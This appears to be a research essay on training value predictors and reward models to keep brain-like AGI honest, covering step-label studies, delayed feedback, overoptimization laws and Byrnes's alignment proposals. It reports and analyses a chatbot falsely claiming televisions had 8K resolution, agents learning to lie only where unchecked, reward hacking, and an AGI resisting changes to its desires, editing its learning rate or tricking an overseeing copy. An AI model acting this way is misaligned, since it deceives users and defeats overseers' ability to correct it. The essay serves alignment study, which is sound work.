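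The labels take a lot of computing, because a ten-step solution needs 80 extra continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues say this is still much cheaper than paying people to label the steps.

### A promising step and a correct step

Sampled continuations measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point. That is what a value predictor should estimate, but it differs from whether the step is correct. An arithmetic slip gets a high label if the model nearly always corrects it two lines later, while a correct first step on a very hard problem gets a low one.

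In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from the Qwen language model team measured how much this difference matters. They trained predictors on step labels from sampling, from a large language model acting as judge, and from people. The first test was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The second was to choose the best of eight solutions, scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

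| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Score for finding errors | Accuracy when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The predictor trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the least training data. Its labels came from only one set of competition problems, but it also did best on harder problems from elsewhere. When the predictors had to choose one of eight solutions, the one trained on the larger set of sampled labels did slightly better than the others. None of them beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2 percent of the time.

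The second test rewards a predictor for approving any solution with the right answer, even if its steps are wrong. The error-finding test included some solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The predictor trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8 percent of these, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues also hand-checked solutions with right answers and found that flawed steps were more common on harder problems.

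This helps explain why Wang, Li and colleagues had reported that their automatic labels worked better than human ones. They compared the predictors by how well each one chose final answers. They also thought the human labels were at a disadvantage because there were only a quarter as many and people had labelled another model's solutions.

The difference matters for Byrnes's purposes. Sampling from the middle of a dishonest sales conversation would show how likely the sale was, so an effective lie would get a high label. A predictor trained on these labels would be accurate about sales, but a predictor of honesty needs labels for the statement itself, from someone who knows whether it was true.

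Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only the solutions where sampling and the model judge agreed on which step was wrong. About 40 percent remained, and a predictor trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter predictor, which used this filter on a larger collection, scored 73.5 for finding errors. It also found the error in 53.9 percent of the solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The filter removes mistakes that only one method makes, but a wrong label stays in if both miss an error. *R-PRM* (2025) also says that sampled labels take a lot of computation and are biased and noisy, and it calls the shortage of good step labels an unsolved problem.

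### Value predictors for long reasoning

Sampling whole continuations is often too slow, so developers can train a network to predict the result directly. They usually do this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a value network estimates the chance of success at each point in the model's answer. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during a step, PPO makes that step more likely in future.

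Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate these networks were in *VinePPO*. They sampled 256 continuations from each of many points in a model's solutions to competition maths problems, which gave them a nearly exact success rate for each point. Early in training, few of the value network's estimates were within 0.05 of the true rate, and the share eventually rose to 65 percent.

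The network was much worse at comparing steps. For most of training, when the researchers gave it five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would. Yet it scored well on the standard measure of fit, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in results. A network can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps on the same problem. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, so an error of 0.1 can easily put five similar steps in the wrong order.

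The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the outcome was closer and should have been easier to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

They replaced the network with nine sampled continuations at each step and kept the rest of PPO the same. The new estimates were within 0.05 of the true rate 70 to 90 percent of the time. Each round of training took longer, up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the models needed fewer rounds, so the smaller one matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in about two thirds.

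Sampling works here because a program can return to any point in a text by giving the model the same words again. Chess and Go programs can also return to an earlier position. But a robot can't go back to before it dropped a plate, and an agent can't go back to before it sent an email. When an agent acts in the world, it usually gets one outcome per attempt and has to rely on a learned predictor.

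Later work suggests that the training set-up causes at least part of the trouble. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studies long chains of thought, the extended reasoning a model produces before its answer, and identifies two causes. The value network's first estimates are biased because the network starts out poorly matched to the language model, and the signal from the final verdict weakens before it reaches the early steps.

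In a mixed label, the final reward counts for less the earlier the point being labelled. With λ = 0.95, its weight in the label for a point 100 tokens before the end is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent (a token is a word or part of one). The rest comes from the network's own later estimates. If those are wrong, a correct final reward does little to fix the early estimates.

The proposed remedy is to train the value network on the language model's answers before changing the language model, then use separate settings for the labels that train each of them. This clearly beat ordinary PPO on maths, programming and science questions. Value predictors can therefore work on long reasoning, but one trained the ordinary way may look accurate overall and still be unable to tell a good next step from a bad one.

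### Judging at once or after the consequences

Most of what people want from an assistant can't be checked automatically, so developers ask people to judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

People usually give these verdicts as soon as a conversation ends, before they have acted on the advice, so they are rating their own prediction of how it will turn out, which the assistant has just influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if the verdict comes after the consequences.

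Their main experiment used simulated shoppers, played by a large language model. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution and could buy one of three or none. The chatbot could see every feature, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper model then compared pairs of conversations, either right after deciding what to buy or after also learning how the purchase had turned out, for example that the television did not have 8K resolution. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons.

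They also calculated how much each shopper really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,200 scored 0.8.

| Verdicts used to train the chatbot | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
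|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

These results are for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO. The chatbot trained on immediate verdicts had almost perfect ratings, but its average benefit was −0.71, which means that at least 71 percent of shoppers bought something unsuitable. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on later verdicts told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

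Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained both ways. Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, rating the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts 3.74 out of 5 on average and the other 3.69. Once the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The first chatbot's users had an average benefit of −0.16, and 64 percent regretted their decision, compared with 0.43 and 23 percent for the second's users.

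The people in this study were real, but the consequences were simulated in both training and the test. The researchers think this is acceptable in training because the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's sales talk. If the simulator is wrong about televisions, it is equally wrong whatever the chatbot claims, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot. The chatbot's own model was a less accurate simulator than the large model, but training with it still turned a large loss into a small benefit.

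The simulation was also easy, since it mostly involved determining whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. If an agent proposes a new way to run a city's water supply, a simulator might overlook the same danger the agent missed, and a person who judged the simulated result would approve the plan.

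They also give a formula for how much a judge can miss by stopping too early. If the judge sees the consequences for *N* further steps, the comparison between two ways of behaving can be off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(*r*_max − *r*_min)/(1 − γ)

Here *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 for a judge who sees no further steps, about 1.1 for one who sees 20, and about 0.05 for one who sees 50. The limit shrinks quickly because discounting makes distant harm count for very little. With γ = 0.999, the limit is still about 950 after 50 steps.

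Waiting helps only when the consequences reveal what was wrong. In the test with people, those who didn't buy anything got no new information. If a chatbot had falsely told a shopper that no television was suitable, the shopper would still have believed it when giving the second rating.

### Could people grade the agent's thoughts?

In Byrnes's model of the brain, the innate circuits respond to thoughts while the animal is still having them. A person could try to do the same for an AGI by reading its thoughts and sending back the labels. Byrnes rejects this for reasons of speed, manpower and legibility.

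Byrnes guesses that an AGI running at the speed of a human brain would have about ten thoughts per second, each of which would need a reward and perhaps dozens of other labels. In eight hours it would have 288,000 thoughts. A grader who spent ten seconds on each would need 800 hours, or a hundred eight-hour days, to label them. Byrnes expects AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he thinks there could soon be millions of them.

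Even if there were enough graders, they would be looking at patterns of activity in an enormous world-model, including concepts the AGI had invented. Byrnes compares this to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a printout of the connections in his brain.

A reader replied that nobody would have to do that. The innate circuits don't understand thoughts about chess either. They train predictors of things they can recognise, and the predictors deal with the thoughts. People in the same position would train predictors of things they understand, such as the Earth's future climate, without ever looking at the raw activity. The reader added that a complete list of what people need might be too hard to write. Byrnes accepted the point and changed his text in March 2026.

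In his revised version, he considers having people grade the predictors' scores, so that a grader who sees "honesty 0.2" marks the thought as bad. He sees little benefit in this, because everyone already knows that honesty is good and a program could apply that rule much faster. Applying a rule to the scores solves the problems of speed and legibility once the honesty predictor exists, but the predictor still needs a source of labels.

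He also considers using another AGI as the grader. He doubts that it could follow the thoughts of an equally capable AGI in real time, even if it ran much faster. The grader would also have to be safe already, so somebody would first have to build a safe AGI by another method.

That leaves the AGI's actions, which are slower and easier to understand. People could press a reward button when they approve of an action or, as in RLHF, train a model on their ratings to keep up with the AGI. Byrnes thinks this approach is doomed.

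### Labels that record being caught

Suppose an agent makes 100 statements, 20 of which are lies. The people who label them detect 12 of the lies and label the other 88 statements honest, including the eight lies they missed.

The damage depends on what information the predictor has. If nothing in the context distinguishes the lies that people detect from the ones they miss, the predictor has to give all 20 the same score. Their average label for honesty is 8/20 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a true statement, so every lie is penalised, but by too little.

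An agent's internal activity may well represent whether anybody can check a statement. Suppose the 12 detected lies were about things people could check, such as whether a file exists, and the other eight were about things they couldn't, such as why the agent chose a method.

| Statement | Number | Score if detectability doesn't show | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie that people can check | 12 | 0.4 | 0 |
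| Lie that people can't check | 8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The predictor in the last column fits its labels perfectly, but it has learned to predict whether anybody will object. If a lie would improve a plan's task score by 0.5, an agent with the less informed predictor won't tell it, because lying lowers the honesty score by 0.6. An agent with the better informed predictor will lie whenever nobody can check. It will also stop telling the lies that people detect, so the number of detected lies falls from 12 to 0, which looks like complete success in the labellers' records. As with any consistent labelling error, collecting more labels would only increase the predictor's confidence.

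Byrnes made this argument in 2025 about rewards that depend only on behaviour. Punishing an AI for lying seems like a great idea to him, but he thinks such rewards can only punish it for getting caught, since nobody can punish a lie without detecting it. That seems like a terrible idea to him because it would train a more skilful liar. Liang and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2024 that supports him, in which feedback from people who can't see everything an assistant does could teach it to deceive them.

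One reply is to make detection harder to predict. Suppose an inspector picks one statement in ten at random and investigates it until the truth is certain. If the penalty for each detected lie is 20, the average penalty per lie is 2, which is more than the 0.5 a lie gains. This works as long as the agent can't tell which statements the inspector will pick and the investigation does establish the truth. A capable agent would have a reason to look for lies that no investigation could expose.

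Labellers could also stop labelling unchecked statements as honest, and label only the statements they can check. A predictor of deception might have two inputs, "this is false" and "nobody can check this", whose weights both start at 0. The second input is then always 0 during training, so its weight stays at 0, while the weight of the first approaches 1. When the agent later considers a lie that nobody can check, the predictor gives it a deception score close to 1, although it has never received a label for such a lie.

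The example depends on the agent representing falsehood in the same way whether or not anybody can check. A network could instead develop separate representations, and deception probes have often failed on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. The labellers also have to know what they have really checked. If the agent forges the evidence, they will confidently label the lie as honest. Still, the change takes little effort, since it only requires the labellers to admit when they don't know.

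Delayed verdicts help in a similar way, because a lie that seems convincing at first may be obvious a few days later. Delay exposes some lies that would otherwise go undetected, but the agent still has a reason to prefer lies that are never discovered.

Byrnes mentions a more hopeful outcome, in which training produces an AGI that wants to be honest and also wants not to get caught. He thinks this mixture might be good enough, though he calls it fraught. Whether it works would depend on how strong each motive was when the two favored different actions. Labels for detected lies give no information about that, because both motives count against every lie that people detect.

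### Letting an untrained agent act

An agent has to act before its own conduct can be labelled. This does no harm when a chess program loses a million games or a language model writes a million pages of bad algebra. But a predictor can learn from the agent's own conduct that deleting a hospital's records is bad only if the agent deletes some.

Rare disasters are the worst case. If one plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster, an agent that carries out 100,000 plans during training will cause about ten. Ten examples are very few for a network that must learn to recognise many kinds of disaster.

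Developers can reduce the danger by training the agent in a simulation or on an isolated computer, where the records it deletes belong to nobody. But an agent that can tell a simulation from the real world has another cue in its context, much like the cue for whether anybody can check a statement. If every label comes from simulated hospitals, the predictor's score for deleting a real hospital's records will depend on how the predictor generalises.

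Another precaution is to train the predictor on labelled video before the agent starts acting. If the video includes people getting hurt, the predictor could block the most dangerous plans early in training. The first-person problem matters less here, because a plan in which people get hurt should score badly whoever carries it out.

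## Keeping the predictor accurate after training

When the labelled video runs out, the programmers have to decide whether the predictor should keep learning. In Byrnes's proposal, they freeze it just before the AGI starts work. A frozen predictor can't learn errors from bad labels, but its inputs come from the AGI's world-model, which keeps changing.

Byrnes doesn't think the programmers could freeze the world-model too, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He compares lacking this ability to having complete amnesia for new events.

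### When an input changes its meaning

Suppose a deception predictor has two inputs, one active when someone's words contradict their beliefs and the other when someone conceals something. Every lie in the training videos involved both, so each input has a weight of 0.5 and a lie scores 1.

After the programmers freeze the predictor, the AGI starts managing a company's computers and deals with encrypted messages all day. Its world-model gradually starts using the concealment feature to represent encryption. It now represents concealment with a new feature, which has a weight of 0 because it played no part in training.

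| Plan | Deception score when frozen | Deception score now |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to a customer to hide a fault | 1 | 0.5 |
| Report the fault honestly | 0 | 0 |
| Report the fault honestly in an encrypted message | 0 | 0.5 |

The lie and the honest encrypted report now have the same score, although no parameter in the predictor has changed. Predictive learning can change what a feature means in the world-model because its objective doesn't include keeping the predictor accurate. Real networks usually spread a concept over many features, so the scores would probably change gradually rather than suddenly.

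The programmers could notice the problem by replaying an old clip of a lie, since its label is still 1 but the predictor now outputs 0.5. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might have to return to labelled video occasionally to keep its predictors accurate as its world-model changes. In this example, training on the old clips again would bring the weights for contradiction and concealment to 0.75 and 0.25, and lies would score 1 again.

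If none of the old clips shows encryption, though, the honest encrypted report keeps its score of 0.5, because the update rule doesn't change the weight of an inactive input. The labellers would need new clips about whatever the AGI has learned since, and they can't film a technology before the AGI invents it.

### Learning on the job

A predictor that keeps learning can adapt to changes in the world-model, but it then needs labels from the AGI's real work. If these labels are poor, it will unlearn what the videos taught it. For example, if the system records "not deceptive" whenever nobody complains, and the learning rate is 0.02, the score for a familiar kind of lie falls from 1 to below 0.5 after 35 unnoticed lies, and to about 0.13 after 100. Lies the AGI reads in other people's email would lower the score in the same way as its own.

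Byrnes compares the programmers to a new president who wants to serve the public and worries about becoming corrupt. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and ask her to report anything suspicious. But this oversight doesn't determine what the president will want in a few years.

Programmers, unlike the president, could keep a copy of the AGI from before it started work and let the copy veto some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable and maybe even good, but the later version might learn to trick the copy. It might also have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back.

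### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes discusses the general problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers an AGI that keeps updating its desires as it works, which brings them closer to whatever the programmers' reward function rewards, including exploiting its loopholes. If the function rewards positive feedback from people, the AGI might eventually kidnap their families to get it.

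Programmers can avoid this by stopping the updates to the AGI's desires, but then the AGI has to apply old concepts to new situations. If its fixed goal were "human flourishing", a very powerful AGI would look for the future that best matched its old concept. Byrnes imagines it might stop society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless modified game of *The Sims*, if that matched better than anything it could do with real people.

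Stopping after a fixed time resembles a standard remedy for overfitting, which works because a model learns the broad pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that the comparison holds, because the desire programmers intend may be no simpler than a similar one they don't. He expects an AGI to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading people, so even stopping very early would preserve the wrong desire.

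He is more interested in allowing only some updates, which is how he thinks human compassion works. In his theory, the predictor that recognises another person always produces an output, but its learning rate is zero unless the senses detect a real person. He imagines a supernatural being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he vaporizes a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering feels bad. He has never met an alien, and years of thinking about absent people haven't trained that feeling away. The equivalent for an artificial deception predictor would be to update it only on labelled clips and on statements that somebody has checked.

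The AGI might also prevent the updates itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to acquire a desire for them, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. It could also edit its own learning rate. Byrnes thinks programmers should expect this resistance by default, since an agent with plans for the distant future will usually do less to achieve them if its desires change. But he doesn't consider it inevitable, because people often welcome how their desires change with age. The resistance would protect good desires, but an AGI with bad ones might refuse to go back to the labelled videos that could correct them.

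Byrnes also thinks people underestimate the danger of freezing a concept, because their own concepts seem to extend easily to new cases. When a person wonders whether some strange future counts as flourishing, she imagines it from several angles and notices how she feels. The AGI in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* has no human reactions to consult, even if its programmers initially found the right concept.

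A reader replied that Claude models already reason about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from their training text and later training. The reader also thinks much of human morality comes from culture, since for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that strange futures aren't really unfamiliar to language models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The reader gives a good reason to think a world-model could contain much of the knowledge needed to extend a moral concept. But a frozen predictor would still have to use that knowledge, and its weights were fixed before the AGI acquired some of it.

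### Why searching for high scores finds mistakes

A predictor can be right about nearly every plan and still be wrong about the one the agent chooses. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is worthless but mistakenly gets a score of 1, and no good plan scores above 0.9. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans has a 0.1 percent chance of picking a worthless one. If it compares 50,000 plans, the chance is 99 percent.

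*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of failure develops in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

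They then looked for answers that a proxy scored highly, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by training the language model with reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder, the true score rose and then fell.

They described the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score follows these formulas:

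- best of *n*: true score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors count against it later. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

| Answers compared | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
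| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer with the highest proxy score is no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, as the proxy's score rises, the true score would rise half as much on average, rather than fall.

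Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the proxy's errors get worse as the answers become less like its training examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length had stopped helping. This is worrying for Byrnes's AGI, because people would want it to find plans unlike any in the labelled clips. Gao and colleagues also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

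Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given distance, though the researchers suspected this result was sensitive to their settings. Training without a separate reward model didn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score.

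### Larger predictors, more labels and fresh labels

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies did better, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. But proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger language model to produce the answers didn't make the true score peak much earlier. That is mildly reassuring, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

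Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much adding labels helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true score it could reach on 128 new prompts.

Their theory starts from the fact that *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers. If the true scores of the answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of *m* answers is on average no more than σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. Labels provide no information about the answers that nobody compared, so

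gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, since *K* should grow roughly as log(*pM*). An agent with twice as many labels can safely compare about twice as many answers.

The measured peaks fitted a straight line when plotted against √log *M*, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.571 for a line based on *M*. For that proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as √log *M*. If the trend continued, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The larger proxies showed the same slow growth, as did proxies trained on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

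These results are optimistic in one respect, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the true score. Neither experiment includes consistent mistakes by the labellers, such as approving lies they can't detect.

Another possible safeguard is to train several predictors (an ensemble) and trust the more pessimistic ones. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced the damage. The title of one of those papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Predictors trained on the same examples can share mistakes. If ten predictors have all learned to reward length, all ten will give a long, bad answer a high score.

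Fresh labels look more promising on paper. Developers can stop partway, collect labels on the answers that the model now gives, and train a new proxy before going on. Gao and colleagues calculated that *k* equal rounds of this would give

true score = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 8, the true score is about −0.3 with one round and 5.2 with four. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. They expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It gives some support to Byrnes's idea of returning to labelled video, provided the new clips show the kinds of plans the AGI is now considering.

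Byrnes thinks that keeping an AGI close to labelled behaviour would be of little use. In his view, an AGI would have to come up with strategies that nobody has tried, because otherwise it couldn't compete with a rogue AGI that had no such limits. That makes it important to notice when a plan is too unfamiliar for the predictor to judge.

### Signs that a predictor is out of its depth

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch the AGI's thoughts and recognise such cases. He suggests four signs it could look for.

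If the predictor outputs a probability for each possible score, as in classification, it might spread those probabilities widely when a plan is unfamiliar. A wide spread is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, though, because a familiar plan that depends on a coin toss also produces one, and networks can be confident and wrong about things they have never seen.

A disagreement between predictors that normally agree could also expose a strange plan, even when each predictor is confident. For example, the scores for helpfulness and for what an ethical person would do might rarely differ by more than 0.2 in the labelled clips, but a new plan might score 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. This check would miss a plan that both predictors overrate.

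Another sign is a prediction error that keeps switching between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of one plan, much as a person feels torn. Byrnes gives talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith as a hard case for helpfulness. The plan might seem good when the AGI thinks about the man's happiness and bad when it thinks about his present wishes. Familiar dilemmas can cause the same reaction, so this sign would produce some false alarms.

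Finally, the world-model might settle on an interpretation to which it assigns a very low probability, which suggests that the AGI is confused. This sign doesn't depend on the value predictors, but it could easily be absent in the encryption example, because encrypted messages had become routine for the world-model by the time the predictor was misjudging them.

Even an imperfect alarm would help. In the example with 50,000 plans, about five are worthless plans with mistaken scores of 1. If the alarm independently catches 99 percent of such plans, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 99 percent to about 5 percent. But if the agent compares 5 million plans, the chance rises back to 99 percent. If the misses have a common cause, a capable agent could also learn what kinds of plans don't set off the alarm.

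### Rejecting the plan or asking for help

Byrnes thinks detecting an unfamiliar case is easier than deciding what the AGI should do next, and he doesn't know of a good answer to the second problem. The simplest response is to give the plan a negative value, so that the AGI drops it. An AGI that did this too often would do nothing, which is safe unless it is in charge of something that needs action, such as an aeroplane on fire. Byrnes would accept some paralysis in the first AGIs, since they could still do useful work such as designing safer successors. But if an AGI never got anything done, its programmers would probably keep reducing its caution until it did, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

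The alarm could instead stop the AGI so that people can decide what to do. Byrnes describes a deliberately crude version, in which the program prints the AGI's internal activity and its predictors' scores, and the programmers work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand. He doubts that people could keep up, for the same reasons that they couldn't grade every thought. A person can look at a picture that an image classifier has trouble labeling, but an AGI's thought may have no form that a person could understand. People explain difficult ideas by working out what the listener knows and choosing their words accordingly, and Byrnes doesn't expect a simple program to do that.

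An AGI that wanted to help could do the explaining itself. It would ask when it was unsure, and could learn to recognise its doubts and find out how its supervisor preferred to be asked. But this version works only if the AGI's motives are right, which defeats the alarm's purpose of protecting people from an AGI whose motives are wrong. The AGI would also have to extend the learned concept "ask when unsure" to unfamiliar cases. Byrnes wonders what it would do if its supervisor were drunk or dead, or if it could get the answer it wanted by asking a leading question.

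Christiano argued in 2017 that a roughly helpful AGI would want to fix its own flaws in ways that people would like, so its motives would improve over time. He described this as a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl where a ball rolls to the bottom from many starting points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects powerful AGIs to care about what the future will be like, and thinks this is incompatible with accepting correction. An agent that wants a particular future has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals.

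Byrnes isn't convinced by either argument. In response to Christiano's, he says that a wish to help depends on other learned concepts, such as what it means for a person to want something and how people normally communicate. If those concepts drift, he doesn't think the wish to help will correct them. For example, an AGI's idea of what its supervisor wants might gradually turn into what she can be persuaded to approve. If it then checked whether it was still being helpful, it would take her approval as confirmation that it was.

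Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky and argues that an agent can care about both the future and how it behaves. People care about both, and human societies have still developed science and a world economy. An AGI with a similar mix of concerns could be capable and still accept correction.

He is uncertain but leans pessimistic. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers the possibility that an AGI's desires about the future would eventually overwhelm its desires to be honest and helpful. He thinks an AGI needs both kinds of desire, so its programmers couldn't avoid the conflict by leaving one out.
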